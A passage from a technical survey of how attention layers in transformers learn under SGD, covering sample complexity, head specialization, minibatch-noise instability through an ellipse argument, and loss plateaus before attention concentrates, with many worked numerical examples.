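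In high dimension, the population loss again depends on only a few numbers, such as the trace of the product of the two layers' matrices. Describing how these numbers change during training takes an infinite system of equations, because the rate of change of the trace of a product of two matrices depends on traces of products of three, which depend on traces of products of four, and so on. Xu and colleagues prove that one-pass SGD follows this system if the step size is at most of order $1/(d\log d)$. Cutting the system off at some level causes an error that shrinks exponentially as the level rises.

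With tied key and query matrices, $S = WW^\top$, they prove under mild conditions that weak recovery takes on the order of $d^2\log d$ examples. For $d = 1{,}000$, $d^2\log d$ is about 6.9 million, or about seven examples for each entry of $S$. At these step sizes, the noise disappears from the limiting path and only makes recovery slower, by forcing the steps to be small.

Training the merged matrix $S$ directly can fail on the same number of examples. A tied matrix $WW^\top$ always has a positive trace, and so does a teacher of the same form, so their raw overlap is positive from the start even though they share no structure yet. This overlap is of order one instead of order $1/\sqrt d$, so an update proportional to a power of it does not vanish. A random merged matrix lacks this initial overlap. In simulations at $d = 400$ on targets built from $\mathrm{He}_2$ and $\mathrm{He}_3$, the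 tied layer approached the teacher while the merged matrix stayed near its starting overlap. Merging the matrices to simplify a proof can therefore remove a way for training to escape the uninformative start.

With separate key and query matrices, training has a fast and a slow phase. The average score adjusts first, about $d$ times faster than the rest of the matrix. If this shift creates a nonzero push towards the teacher, weak recovery again takes about $d^2\log d$ examples. If the shift preserves the original symmetry, the layer stalls over that number of examples, although it may escape later. In simulations at $d = 800$, the layer began to escape for the harder targets, but increasingly slowly.

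The theorems assume sufficiently strong weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, but the simulations did not need it. Xu and colleagues leave training on a finite dataset as an open problem and note that it can create additional correlations.

### Several heads

When a layer has several heads, they must also learn to split the task between them. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study sequences in which one token has a nonzero mean and the layer has to return that token. The mean can vary between sequences. In one version, it is a constant vector plus a second vector whose sign flips at random. The layer averages the outputs of its heads.

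One-pass SGD follows the population gradient flow when the step size divided by the batch size is small compared with $1/D$, where $D$ is the token dimension. In this regime, all heads first turn towards the constant vector, which takes a fixed amount of flow time and somewhat more than order $D$ examples. The heads then split, with some following the second vector and others its negative. The split takes a flow time of order $\log D$, so it needs somewhat more than order $D\log D$ examples.

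In simulations with $D = 10{,}000$, two heads and ten tokens, the common alignment began around time 1 and the split around time 10. The theoretical curves matched the simulations closely, but only when they started from each run's actual overlaps. When there were several directions, the heads learned those with the largest variance first.

Here too, noise mainly affects the time needed, by limiting the step size. The random initialization also affects when the heads split and how they divide the directions. Sagitova and colleagues attribute the split to small asymmetries in the initialization or from SGD updates. But minibatch noise alone could not separate identical heads, because each batch would give them the same gradients.

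Standard softmax limits what the heads can achieve even with infinite data. A head aligned with one sign of the signal helps little when the sign is reversed, but its attention weights must still sum to one, so it adds noise to the output. When signals come in opposite pairs, no choice of weights brings the layer's error to zero. Sagitova and colleagues avoid this by normalizing the scores of all heads together, so a head with low scores contributes little.

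### Finding the direction without concentrating attention

The previous results bound the time at a small, fixed step size. Another approach shrinks the steps so that the noise in the updates eventually averages out. *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (Truong, 2026) applies this approach to unlabeled sequences with $R$ informative tokens, which share a mean along an unknown direction, and $L - R$ tokens of pure noise. Training adjusts a unit-length query vector to maximize the expected squared length of the attention output, using a fresh sequence at every step.

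By the theorem, when there are many tokens of both kinds, the query converges with probability one to the signal direction or its negative. The step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with steps proportional to $1/t$. Noise then does not change the limit, though it presumably affects how long convergence takes. The theorem gives no convergence rate and therefore no sample complexity.

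The sign matters for selection because a query that points against the signal gives the informative tokens less weight than the noise. The proof relies on the objective rising steadily towards the positive direction. This would make the negative direction unstable, so a random start should usually lead to the right sign. The simulations do not test this because they report only the absolute value of the alignment, which averaged 0.9965 over 30 runs.

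Even the right direction doesn't ensure saturation. At the positive solution, the attention mass on the informative tokens is approximately

$$\frac{R\,e^{\beta\theta}}{R\,e^{\beta\theta} + L - R},$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the signal and $\beta$ sets the sharpness of the softmax. For $\beta\theta = 1$ and 500 tokens of each kind, this is 0.73. With 10,000 noise tokens it falls to 0.12. Truong found that the alignment stayed close to one across this range of noise tokens, and proves that the mass approaches one only if informative tokens vastly outnumber the others. The query length is fixed in this model, so longer training cannot sharpen the attention further. The selection rule stays unfinished although SGD has converged.

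### Does training on text seen once follow the population theory?

One can argue from these results that population theory describes large language models, because their developers train them on most text about once. The argument has four premises:

1. Most training text is new to the model when it appears in a batch.
2. The gradient on new text equals the population gradient on average.
3. The steps are small enough for the noise to average out, so that training follows the population flow.
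4. The flow gets far enough within the run to reach the behaviour that the theorem describes.

This argument is reasonable when patterns are frequent and steps are small, but much weaker for rare patterns, and it depends on what "most text" means.

Suppose 1 per cent of the distinct documents in a corpus appear 100 times each and the rest appear once. The repeated documents then make up about half of the training data. Some repetition is harmless in a formal sense. If a licence text is common on the web, its frequent appearance is part of the distribution, so the gradient is still an unbiased estimate for that distribution, and memorising the licence also lowers the population loss. Extra passes over a fixed sample are different because the weights already depend on the examples being reused.

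In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that training language models for up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as training on an equal amount of new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, however, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that adding passes and parameters eventually led to overfitting, and that the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. Because these experiments measured loss, they support the premise for prediction quality but do not show whether repetition changes the selection rules inside the model.

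The premise about step size is harder to check. The theorems require steps that shrink as the dimension grows, while practitioners choose learning rates for speed and stability. Large steps can also make attention training unstable, as the next section describes. Most developers of language models use Adam or a related method, which rescales the gradient. Even when fresh text makes the gradient unbiased, the rescaled update can be biased, because the average of rescaled gradients can differ from the rescaled average. Suppose the gradient for one weight is $-1$ in nine batches out of ten and $+19$ in the tenth. Its mean is $+1$, so SGD lowers the weight on average. An update that used only the sign of each gradient would raise it on average. Adam averages over recent batches before rescaling, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

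The last premise can fail for rare patterns. For a pattern with exponent 2 and $d = 1{,}000$, the table gives 48,000 examples. If only one example in a hundred contains the pattern, the average gradient is a hundred times smaller, so the flow needs a hundred times as long. If the other examples produce no gradient for this head, the noise variance also falls by a factor of a hundred, and the requirement $n \approx d\tau^2\sigma^2$ gives 4.8 million examples. If they contribute as much noise as the relevant ones, it gives 480 million. A head may therefore still be near its uninformative start for a rare pattern when training ends, even if every document was new. Population theory can describe such a run correctly, but the prediction has to come from the state of the flow when training ends, which a theorem about the flow's limit does not provide. Reusing the few relevant examples can sometimes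 speed up learning.

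## Minibatch noise and the stability of attention training

Minibatch gradients equal the full-batch gradient on average. When the steps are small enough for the noise to average out, as in the theorems of the previous section, minibatch training follows the full-batch path with some jitter. With larger steps, the jitter can carry the weights out of a region that full-batch training would never leave.

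### Where the argument from unbiased gradients fails

Even when every step is right on average, a whole run need not stay close to the full-batch run.

For a quadratic loss, the gradient is linear in the weights, so the average over many runs follows the full-batch path exactly if every step uses an independent batch. Individual runs may still behave very differently from the average. Suppose the loss on an example is $c\,\theta^2/2$, where the curvature $c$ is 0.5 for 80 per cent of examples and 3 for the rest, so the average curvature is 1. With a step size of 1.5, a full-batch step multiplies $\theta$ by $-0.5$, so training converges. A step on a single example multiplies $\theta$ by either 0.25 or $-3.5$. The average factor is still $-0.5$, but the average of $\theta^2$ grows by a factor of 2.5 at every step.

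When the loss is not quadratic, even the average over runs departs from the full-batch path. For example, the loss $L(\theta) = \theta^4/4$ has gradient $\theta^3$. If the first noisy step leaves half of the runs at 0.5 and half at 1.5, the average weight is 1, where the gradient is 1, but the average gradient over the runs is 1.75. Attention has this problem because it multiplies trainable value weights by attention weights that also depend on trainable parameters, which makes the loss non-quadratic.

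Full-batch gradient descent with step size $\eta$ becomes unstable where the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, show that SGD can be unstable at lower curvature. Its stability depends on how $2/\eta$ compares with the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends this analysis to SGD with momentum and finds that the stability limit still depends on batch size.

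### Two numbers and an ellipse

Balasubramanian (2026), in *Unbiased Gradients, Moving Stability Boundaries*, works out the effect exactly for linear attention on in-context regression, the task for which Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved convergence under population gradient flow. If the weights start in a particular plane, gradient descent keeps them there, and two numbers describe the whole run. One of them, $k$, scales the key-query weights, and the other, $v$, scales the value weights. After a rescaling that absorbs the step size, a full-batch step is

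$$k^+ = k - (kv-\mu)\,v, \qquad v^+ = v - (kv-\mu)\,k.$$

The constant $\mu$ is proportional to the step size and depends on the prompts and their answers. The loss is lowest when $kv = \mu$.

With several prompts, the reduction to two numbers is exact if all queries lie along one line and the prompts' second-moment matrices share an eigenvector. Independently drawn prompts satisfy the second condition only approximately, so part of the gradient points out of the plane. This part shrinks like one over the square root of the prompt length.

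Write $e = kv - \mu$ for the error and define

$$D = k^2 + v^2 - \mu kv - (4-\mu^2).$$

For $0 < \mu < 2$, the points with $D = 0$ form an ellipse, with $D < 0$ inside it. Substituting the full-batch step into $D$ gives

$$D^+ = (e^2 + \mu e + 1)\,D.$$

The factor in brackets is positive for every $e$ when $\mu < 2$, so $D$ never changes sign. A full-batch run that starts inside the ellipse therefore never leaves it. Balasubramanian takes the ellipse from earlier work on the same two-number map.

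Weights that stay inside the ellipse are bounded but may not converge. For $\mu < 1$, the solution with $k = v = \sqrt\mu$ attracts nearby points with $k = v$. For $\mu$ between 1 and 2, the solutions repel nearby points, and a typical run keeps moving inside the ellipse.

### Every batch has its own ellipse

A minibatch changes two quantities in the update. Its curvature relative to the average, $\alpha$, takes the place of 1, and its own target term, $\nu$, takes the place of $\mu$:

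$$k^+ = k - (\alpha kv-\nu)\,v, \qquad v^+ = v - (\alpha kv-\nu)\,k.$$

Over random batches, $\alpha$ averages 1 and $\nu$ averages $\mu$. If $|\nu| < 2$, training on this batch alone would also preserve an ellipse,

$$\frac{\alpha\,(k+v)^2}{2+\nu} + \frac{\alpha\,(k-v)^2}{2-\nu} = 4,$$

but one whose size and shape depend on the batch. Some batches may have no such ellipse because their $|\nu|$ is too large. Since every step uses a new batch, successive steps preserve different regions, and a point inside the full-batch ellipse can end up outside it.

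The minibatch step equals the full-batch step plus $\rho$ times the vector $(v, k)$, where the scalar $\rho = \nu - \mu - (\alpha-1)kv$ contains all the noise. At fixed weights, $\rho$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, so the average minibatch step equals the full-batch step.

The average of $D$ behaves differently, because $D$ is a quadratic function of the weights. Adding $\rho\,(v,k)$ to the end point of the full-batch step changes $D$ by a term proportional to $\rho$ and a term $\rho^2(k^2+v^2-\mu kv)$. The first term averages to zero. In the second, the bracket equals $D + 4 - \mu^2$ by the definition of $D$. Therefore

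$$\mathbb{E}[D^+] = (e^2+\mu e+1)\,D + \sigma^2\,(D + 4-\mu^2).$$

On the ellipse, where $D = 0$, this leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[D^+] = (4-\mu^2)\,\sigma^2.$$

A full-batch step from the ellipse would land on it again, but a minibatch step lands outside on average, because mean-zero noise raises the average of any bowl-shaped function. This outward drift matters because full-batch steps do not pull a run on the ellipse back inside. If they pulled strongly inward there, a small amount of noise would not overcome them.

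### Two types of prompt

Balasubramanian illustrates this with a population of two prompt types and $\mu = 0.6$. The common type makes up 80 per cent of prompts and has $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.1$. The rare type has $\alpha = 3$ and $\nu = 2.6$. At the full-batch solution $k = v = \sqrt{0.6}$, the perturbation $\rho$ is $-0.2$ for the common type and $0.8$ for the rare type. The mean of $\rho$ is $0.8 \times (-0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and its variance is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$.

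The variance is also 0.16 at the point $k = 1.98$, $v = 0.30$, which lies on the ellipse and satisfies $kv = 0.6$. A full-batch step would not move this point. A step on a common prompt gives $D = 0.15$ and a step on a rare one gives $D = 2.33$, so both push it outside the ellipse. The average $D$ is 0.58, which is $(4 - 0.36) \times 0.16$.

To judge whether the solution is stable, one might ask what happens to a small difference between $k$ and $v$. Each step multiplies it by about $1-\rho$. If the weights stayed at the solution, the average logarithm of this factor would be

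$$0.8\,\ln 1.2 + 0.2\,\ln 0.2 = -0.176,$$

so the difference would typically shrink by about 16 per cent per step. This is the frozen log rate, and it suggests stability. The mean square of the difference, however, grows by 16 per cent per step, because the average of $(1-\rho)^2$ is 1.16.

The frozen rate can differ from the actual rate because the weights don't stay at the solution. Balasubramanian measured the actual rate on simulated runs that started at the solution with $k = v$. The last column gives the median over runs that stayed inside the ellipse for 25 steps.

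| Batch size | Inside the ellipse for 25 steps | Escaped by step 500 | Median log rate over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | nearly 100% | 0.053 |
| 2 | 82% | 96% | −0.348 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 7% | −0.162 |

For single prompts, the actual rate has the opposite sign from the frozen rate, and about 85 per cent of the surviving runs had a positive rate.

A run can escape in two steps. Starting from $kv = 0.6$, one rare prompt raises $kv$ to 1.94, which is still inside the ellipse. A second raises it to 9.7, past the boundary at 2.6, and every later step increases it further. At batch size 1, the probability of two rare prompts in a row is 0.04.

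Larger batches make a run much less likely to cross the ellipse's boundary. Balasubramanian bounds the probability of crossing in one step from any given point inside the ellipse, and this bound falls exponentially with batch size. The rate depends on how much noise the point can tolerate, so a run that has drifted towards the boundary is at greater risk. At batch size 16, more than 99.9 per cent of the simulated runs kept a safety margin for all 500 steps, and none of those crossed.

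Even so, Balasubramanian proves that in this example training eventually escapes at every finite batch size, for almost every start with $k = v$. The proof shows that no bounded region other than the zero point can contain a run under every possible sequence of batches. If one existed, a run starting at the region's largest product would exceed that product after one batch of only common prompts followed by two of only rare ones. A run that continues forever will meet this sequence infinitely often. The theorem matters little in practice for large batches, because a batch of 16 rare prompts has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-12}$.

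The result also depends on the step size. At $\nu = 2.6$, the steps are too large for the rare type to have a stable ellipse even by itself. At a tenth of the step size, escape from the solution is impossible in this example. The loss on common prompts alone has its minimum at $kv = 0.02$ in the new scaling, and the loss on rare prompts has its minimum at 0.087. If $k = v$ and $kv$ is between these values, every possible batch moves $kv$ towards a point in the same interval without overshooting, so it never leaves.

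The noise at the solution also vanishes if one value of $kv$ minimizes the loss of every batch, because then $\rho = 0$ there and the minibatch steps stop. Balasubramanian proves that if no value does, the weights cannot converge to any nonzero point under a fixed step size. The marked-token task without label noise is closer to the first case, because the right selection rule fits every example. The two-type example is therefore more relevant to tasks where no single setting of the weights fits all the data.

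### Softmax and the effective context length

Balasubramanian extends the analysis to softmax attention on Gaussian regression prompts. The attention weight on token $j$ is proportional to $e^{sZ_j}$, where $Z_j$ is the token's label, scaled to have variance 1, and $s$ measures how strongly attention responds to it. For an infinitely long prompt, the weighted average of the labels is exactly $s$. The prediction is again a product of two numbers, and the full-batch map and its ellipse are the same as for linear attention.

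A prompt of $N$ tokens adds random error, because the weighted average depends on which labels happen to occur. For fixed $s$ and long prompts, its variance is about $e^{s^2}(1+s^2)/N$. Balasubramanian therefore defines an effective context length,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{-s^2}.$$

With 1,024 tokens, the effective number is 1,024 at $s = 0$, 377 at $s = 1$ and 19 at $s = 2$. As attention concentrates, the output depends on fewer tokens and becomes noisier. At $s = 3$ the formula gives less than one token, so it can no longer be taken literally.

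Larger batches also reduce this error, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B N_{\text{eff}}}$ for $B$ independent prompts. Differences between types of prompt add noise proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$, regardless of prompt length.

The error matters most for a step that would land just inside the ellipse if the prompt were infinitely long. If the expected end point is half a standard deviation inside, the probability of crossing approaches 31 per cent as the prompt gets longer. If it is one standard deviation inside, the probability approaches 16 per cent. In simulations with 64 to 2,048 tokens, the crossing rate was somewhat higher for short prompts and fell towards these values as prompts got longer. The rate for a single step with the full weight matrices, instead of the two numbers, approached the same limits.

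The context length need not shrink in every task where attention saturates. In this regression, attention concentrates on the tokens with the most extreme labels, and these differ randomly from prompt to prompt. In a task where one token carries the answer, however, concentrating on it removes the influence of the other tokens.

### A test on small language models

Balasubramanian also tested whether small batches have a similar effect in softmax transformers trained on text. The test used four models, each with 1.4 million parameters and two attention layers, trained from different random seeds on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. After 1,800 steps of plain SGD with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.1, their validation losses were between 6.11 and 6.26. Guessing uniformly among the 8,000 tokens would give 8.99, so the models had learned something but were still weak.

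From each checkpoint, Balasubramanian took one step with a random batch of 8, 32 or 128 sequences and compared it with a reference step averaged over 1,024 sequences. Both versions then trained on the same data for 12 more steps. The main comparison used learning rates between 0.15 and 0.30, at which the reference run's loss stayed below that of uniform guessing for 100 steps.

| Size of the first batch | Mean change in largest curvature | Median peak of loss relative to the reference |
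|---|---|---|
| 8 | +56% | +30% |
| 32 | +11% | +19% |
| 128 | +0.9% | +17% |

The middle column compares the largest curvature of the loss, measured on a fixed set of 32 sequences just after the first step. The last column gives the largest proportional excess over the reference loss during the continuation, converted from logarithms. At batch size 8, the typical gradient error was about three to four times as long as the reference gradient.

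Both effects grew as the batch shrank in all four models. The curvature result also held at higher learning rates, just below those at which the reference run failed. This is reasonable evidence that gradient noise that averages to zero can raise the curvature on average. But it comes from a single architecture and dataset, and it concerns one perturbed step at learning rates above the one used in training. Balasubramanian did not find an ellipse in these models and calls the experiment a qualitative bridge to the theory.

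A single step is also a poor guide to long runs, in which SGD can keep the full-batch curvature below $2/\eta$. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) sets out to explain this effect. A small batch may therefore raise the curvature at one step even though continued training with small batches leads to flatter regions.

The comparison also holds the learning rate fixed, while practitioners can lower it for smaller batches. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tuned the learning rate and other optimizer settings separately for batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. A model with 30 million parameters trained stably even on single sequences, including with plain SGD, and reached its lowest loss at the smallest batch size. Small batches therefore do not by themselves make training unstable. At a given point in Balasubramanian's model, the random part of a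 step is proportional to $\eta/\sqrt{B}$, so keeping it the same size when going from 16 prompts to one requires a quarter of the step size.

### Whether noise changes the selection rule

Leaving a stable region during training does not necessarily make a model select a different position. Balasubramanian's linear model has no attention mass, and its two numbers only set the strength of a fixed pattern. The WikiText-2 experiment measured loss and curvature but not attention. After an unstable step, a model could diverge, recover the same rule or settle on another one, and these results do not show which occurs.

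There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 that minibatch noise changes which positions attention selects. The most relevant experiment on language models concerns induction heads, which attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained two-layer models on a billion tokens with batch sizes from 4 to 512. Induction heads formed at every batch size, so noise did not change the type of rule the models learned, but batch size affected when the rule appeared and how strong it became. Their fitted formula implies that with a batch eight times larger, induction heads form after about 46 per cent as many updates but 3.7 times as many tokens.

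Models trained with larger batches also put less attention mass on the right token at the end of training. Lower noise could explain this, but so could undertraining, because the number of tokens was fixed and larger batches therefore meant far fewer updates. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, a batch size of 512 allows about 1,900 updates, compared with about 244,000 at a batch size of 4.

*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) provides better evidence that noise can change the structure of the attention weights. The paper studies Muon, an optimizer that sets all nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to one before each step. Without noise, strong and weak directions therefore grow at the same rate. With noise, a weak direction's gradient often has the wrong sign, and the wrong steps partly cancel the right ones. For a gradient component $g$ and Gaussian noise of standard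 deviation $\sigma$, the average step is $\operatorname{erf}\big(g/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$. With $\sigma = 1$, components of 0.1 and 0.3 give average steps of 0.08 and 0.24, whereas both steps would be 1 without noise. The noise from small batches thus lets the model learn strong directions first.

In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the query-key product, a measure of how many directions carry substantial weight, rose by about 42 per cent from the smallest to the largest batch. This shows that the query-key weights changed, but rank does not measure which positions receive attention, and two layers with different ranks could still select the same token. The mechanism depends on Muon. Jacobs and Burkholz note that under gradient flow, noise with mean zero leaves the expected dynamics unchanged. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep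 Linear Networks* (2026) summarizes findings that SGD noise can favour sparser or simpler solutions in linear networks without attention, so noise can probably have a similar effect without Muon.

Attention patterns can vary between training runs that differ only in random seed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained many copies of small language models and matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the attention patterns was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In contrast, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token appeared after roughly a thousand steps in every seed, although in different places in the network.

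These differences could come entirely from the starting weights. The runs of Arnaboldi and colleagues, which ended at either a content-based or a positional minimum, have the same problem because their random starting weights and their batches both differed. Isolating minibatch noise would require training several copies with the same starting weights, step size and number of updates, varying only the batches, and comparing the attention mass on each position.

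## Attention that selects late or never fully concentrates

Training can stop while the layer is still on a plateau, with almost uniform attention and a loss that has barely moved. It can also stop when the layer ranks the right position first and predicts well, but still places a noticeable share of the attention mass elsewhere. Both states occur under the exact population gradient, so neither necessarily indicates a shortage of data. The push on the right token's score includes the factor $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is that token's attention mass, and this factor is small when $a$ is near 0 or 1. With 4,096 tokens, it is 0.00024 under uniform attention and again when $a$ reaches 0.99976.

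### A plateau near uniform attention

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses the plateau in a very small model. Each input is a sequence of $T$ Gaussian tokens of dimension $d$, scaled so that their expected squared length is 1. The target output is $W^* x_T$, a fixed matrix applied to the last token. The layer's attention depends only on position, with one trainable score for each position, and its output matrix $W$ is also trainable. The layer therefore has to learn both to attend to the last token and to match $W$ to $W^*$.

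If the scores and the output matrix start at zero, two numbers describe the whole population gradient flow. One is the score lead $\Delta$ of the last token over the others. The other is the output scale $w$, defined by $W = (w/\sqrt d)\,W^*$, whose ideal value is $\sqrt d$. With $a$ for the attention mass on the last token, they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{a(\sqrt d - a w)}{d} - \frac{(1-a)^2 w}{d(T-1)},$$

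$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = a(1-a)\left[\frac{w(\sqrt d - a w)}{d} + \frac{(1-a)\,w^2}{d(T-1)}\right].$$

As in the occurrence task, the output weights have to be learned first, which is slow here because the right token starts with only $1/T$ of the attention mass. Once $w$ and $\Delta$ have both grown a little, each makes the other grow faster.

The length of the plateau follows from a short calculation. For long sequences and small $\Delta$, the mass $a$ is about $e^{\Delta}/T$, and the equations reduce to

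$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{e^{\Delta}}{T\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} \approx \frac{w\,e^{\Delta}}{T\sqrt d}.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $d\Delta/dw = w$, so $\Delta = w^2/2$. The time until the growth explodes is then

$$T\sqrt d \int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;T\sqrt d \approx 1.25\,T\sqrt d .$$

For $T = 4{,}096$ and $d = 64$ this is about 41,000 units of training time. Zucchet and colleagues measured the time until the loss had fallen to a fifth of its starting value and fitted the law $1.51\,T^{0.99} d^{0.49}$, which gives 43,700 for the same case. They also estimated the time by linearizing the equations around the start. That estimate has the same factor $T\sqrt d$, but an additional logarithmic factor makes it about four times too long here, because the linearization ignores the exponential in the softmax.

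Almost nothing is visible from outside until the very end of the plateau. The table follows the approximation above for the same case.

| Share of the plateau elapsed | Score lead $\Delta$ | Mass on the right token | Loss relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.0003 | 0.9999 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 0.0009 | 0.9996 |
| 99% | 3.32 | 0.007 | 0.996 |
| 99.9% | 5.41 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

The layer has completed most of the necessary training by 90 per cent of the way through the plateau, but someone who stopped the run there and looked only at the loss would conclude that it had learned nothing. The attention scores would have shown the progress. The ranking is correct from the start, but the attention gap is less than a thousandth.

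The plateau also appears with finite data and finite step sizes. In a simulation with $T = d = 256$, Zucchet and colleagues trained the model by SGD on batches of 32 sequences with a learning rate of 1, starting from random output weights. Over five random seeds, the loss, the attention mass and the output scale followed the two equations closely. By the formula above, escape takes about 5,100 steps at this size, or about 164,000 sequences if every batch is new.

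### Plateaus in larger transformers

Zucchet and colleagues tested whether the pattern survives in a standard architecture by using Adam to train a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer. The relevant token now had a marker and appeared at a random position. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The length of the plateau grew as $T^{0.80} d^{1.29}$, so it increased by a factor of 1.7 when the sequence length doubled and 2.4 when the dimension doubled. The toy model predicts the same qualitative behavior but different exponents, with corresponding factors of about 2.0 and 1.4.

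The optimizer had the largest effect in the ablations. In a one-layer, one-head model, SGD took up to almost 100 times as long as Adam on the hardest settings, and its plateau also grew faster with sequence length. Fixing the position of the relevant token for the whole run shortened the plateau and roughly halved the exponent of $T$. With the position fixed, the marker made almost no difference to the speed.

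They also studied associative recall, in which the model reads a list of key-value pairs and has to return the value that matches a final query. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, which needs concentrated attention in two layers. Both attention patterns formed in a single transition. The time to reach 5 per cent accuracy grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is so high because each pattern can only develop as the other does, but they did not test this.

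*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) helps to separate attention from other possible causes of a plateau. It measures how well a transformer's attention matches the right pattern. This match rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and a nontrivial part of the rise came before the loss dropped. Biasing the attention scores towards or away from the right pattern during training changed the length of the plateau. This is stronger evidence than the timing, because it shows that the state of the attention affects how long the plateau lasts.

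*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used sequences generated by cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed local rules. Context length was the main factor behind longer plateaus, but making a short sequence somewhat longer sometimes shortened the plateau because it gave the model more useful information. In some of the hardest settings, the model made no progress in all 10,000 training steps, so it is unclear whether it was unable to learn the task or just had a longer plateau.

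### Why repetition can shorten a plateau

If a weak initial signal causes the plateau, any change to the data that strengthens the signal should shorten the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues study two such changes.

One way to shorten the plateau is to repeat the relevant token within the sequence. If it appears $B$ times, always at the same positions, uniform attention gives it $B/T$ of the mass instead of $1/T$, and the plateau shrinks in proportion to $1/B$. For $T = 4{,}096$ and $d = 64$, the fitted law gives a plateau of 43,700 time units with one copy and 11,100 with four.

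The other is to repeat content across sequences. With probability $p$, the relevant token is one particular vector $\tilde x$ of length one, and otherwise it is random as before. The output matrix now learns its action on $\tilde x$ faster than its action on other directions. In the direction of $\tilde x$, the relevant token has an average squared component of $p + (1-p)/d$, against $1/d$ without repetition. For $p = 0.1$ and $d = 64$ these are 0.114 and 0.016, so the layer initially learns this direction about seven times as fast. That is enough to start moving the attention, and the greater attention then strengthens the signal for all the other directions. The theory predicts that the plateau shrinks by the factor

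$$\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}.$$

| Repetition probability $p$ | Speedup for $d = 64$ | Speedup for $d = 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 16 |

The speedup also appeared when they measured the loss on sequences without repetition.

In this analysis, repetition changes the data distribution. Training follows the exact population gradient of the changed distribution, which differs from the gradient for the unrepeated sequences on which the model has to succeed. Training on the changed distribution can still help, because the gradient for the unrepeated sequences only gives the direction that reduces their loss fastest at the current weights, and on a plateau no direction reduces it quickly. Progress there depends on how soon later gradients become large. Learning one direction of the output matrix well does little for the immediate loss, but it makes the later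 gradients for the attention scores larger.

The advantage of repetition is temporary, because after the transition the layer still has to learn the unrepeated directions. Each of these now contributes only $(1-p)/d$ of the signal, so a run with repetition is slower in the long run, though in the toy model it still reaches the same solution. In the associative recall experiments, repetition within the context made learning up to four times as fast and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast, even on test data without repetition. Too much repetition led the model to strategies that failed on that test data. For example, if the query usually appears several times, returning the most frequent value works well in training. With heavy repetition, test accuracy sometimes began to rise late in the run, probably because unrepeated cases still occurred occasionally in the training data.

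Reusing a finite dataset, a different kind of repetition, can also speed up learning. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, compared training sets of different sizes on the parity of 6 secret bits among 20. They trained a two-layer feedforward network with full-batch gradient descent. It converged in 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each step on the small set also took less computation, so total computation fell about a hundredfold. Two-layer transformers trained on minibatches also learned faster from small sets, on tasks including modular addition and in-context regression.

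Because training is full-batch, there is no minibatch noise and both datasets pass through the model equally often, so neither reduced noise nor more frequent repetition can explain the difference. Liu, Goel and colleagues attribute it to accidental patterns in the small sample, which make the output layer grow faster. They analyse one hidden unit, with output $\tfrac b2 (w^\top x)^2 - 1$, learning the product of two signs, $y = x_1x_2$. Under the population gradient, the push on $b$ is $w_1w_2$, about $1/d$ in size for a random unit vector $w$. A sample of $N$ examples adds a random error of about $0.9/\sqrt N$. For $d = 100$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the push is 0.01 and the error 0.03, so $b$ grows mainly by chance. This growth helps because the gradient for $w$ is proportional to $b$. Either sign of $b$ works, since $w$ can adjust so that the unit represents the product.

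Two experiments support this account. Training on a small dataset with random labels gave a comparable speedup, although such labels contain no information about the task. Adjusting the initial scale or the learning rate of individual layers removed much of the advantage of small datasets. Repetition therefore seems to compensate for poorly balanced layers, and a better-tuned run on fresh data may not need it. The theorem covers only the feedforward network. The same mechanism is plausible in an attention layer, where output weights and scores depend on each other in a similar way, but nobody has proved it. To reach good final accuracy, training often started on a small subset and then moved to a larger one.

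### Heads that learn one pattern after another

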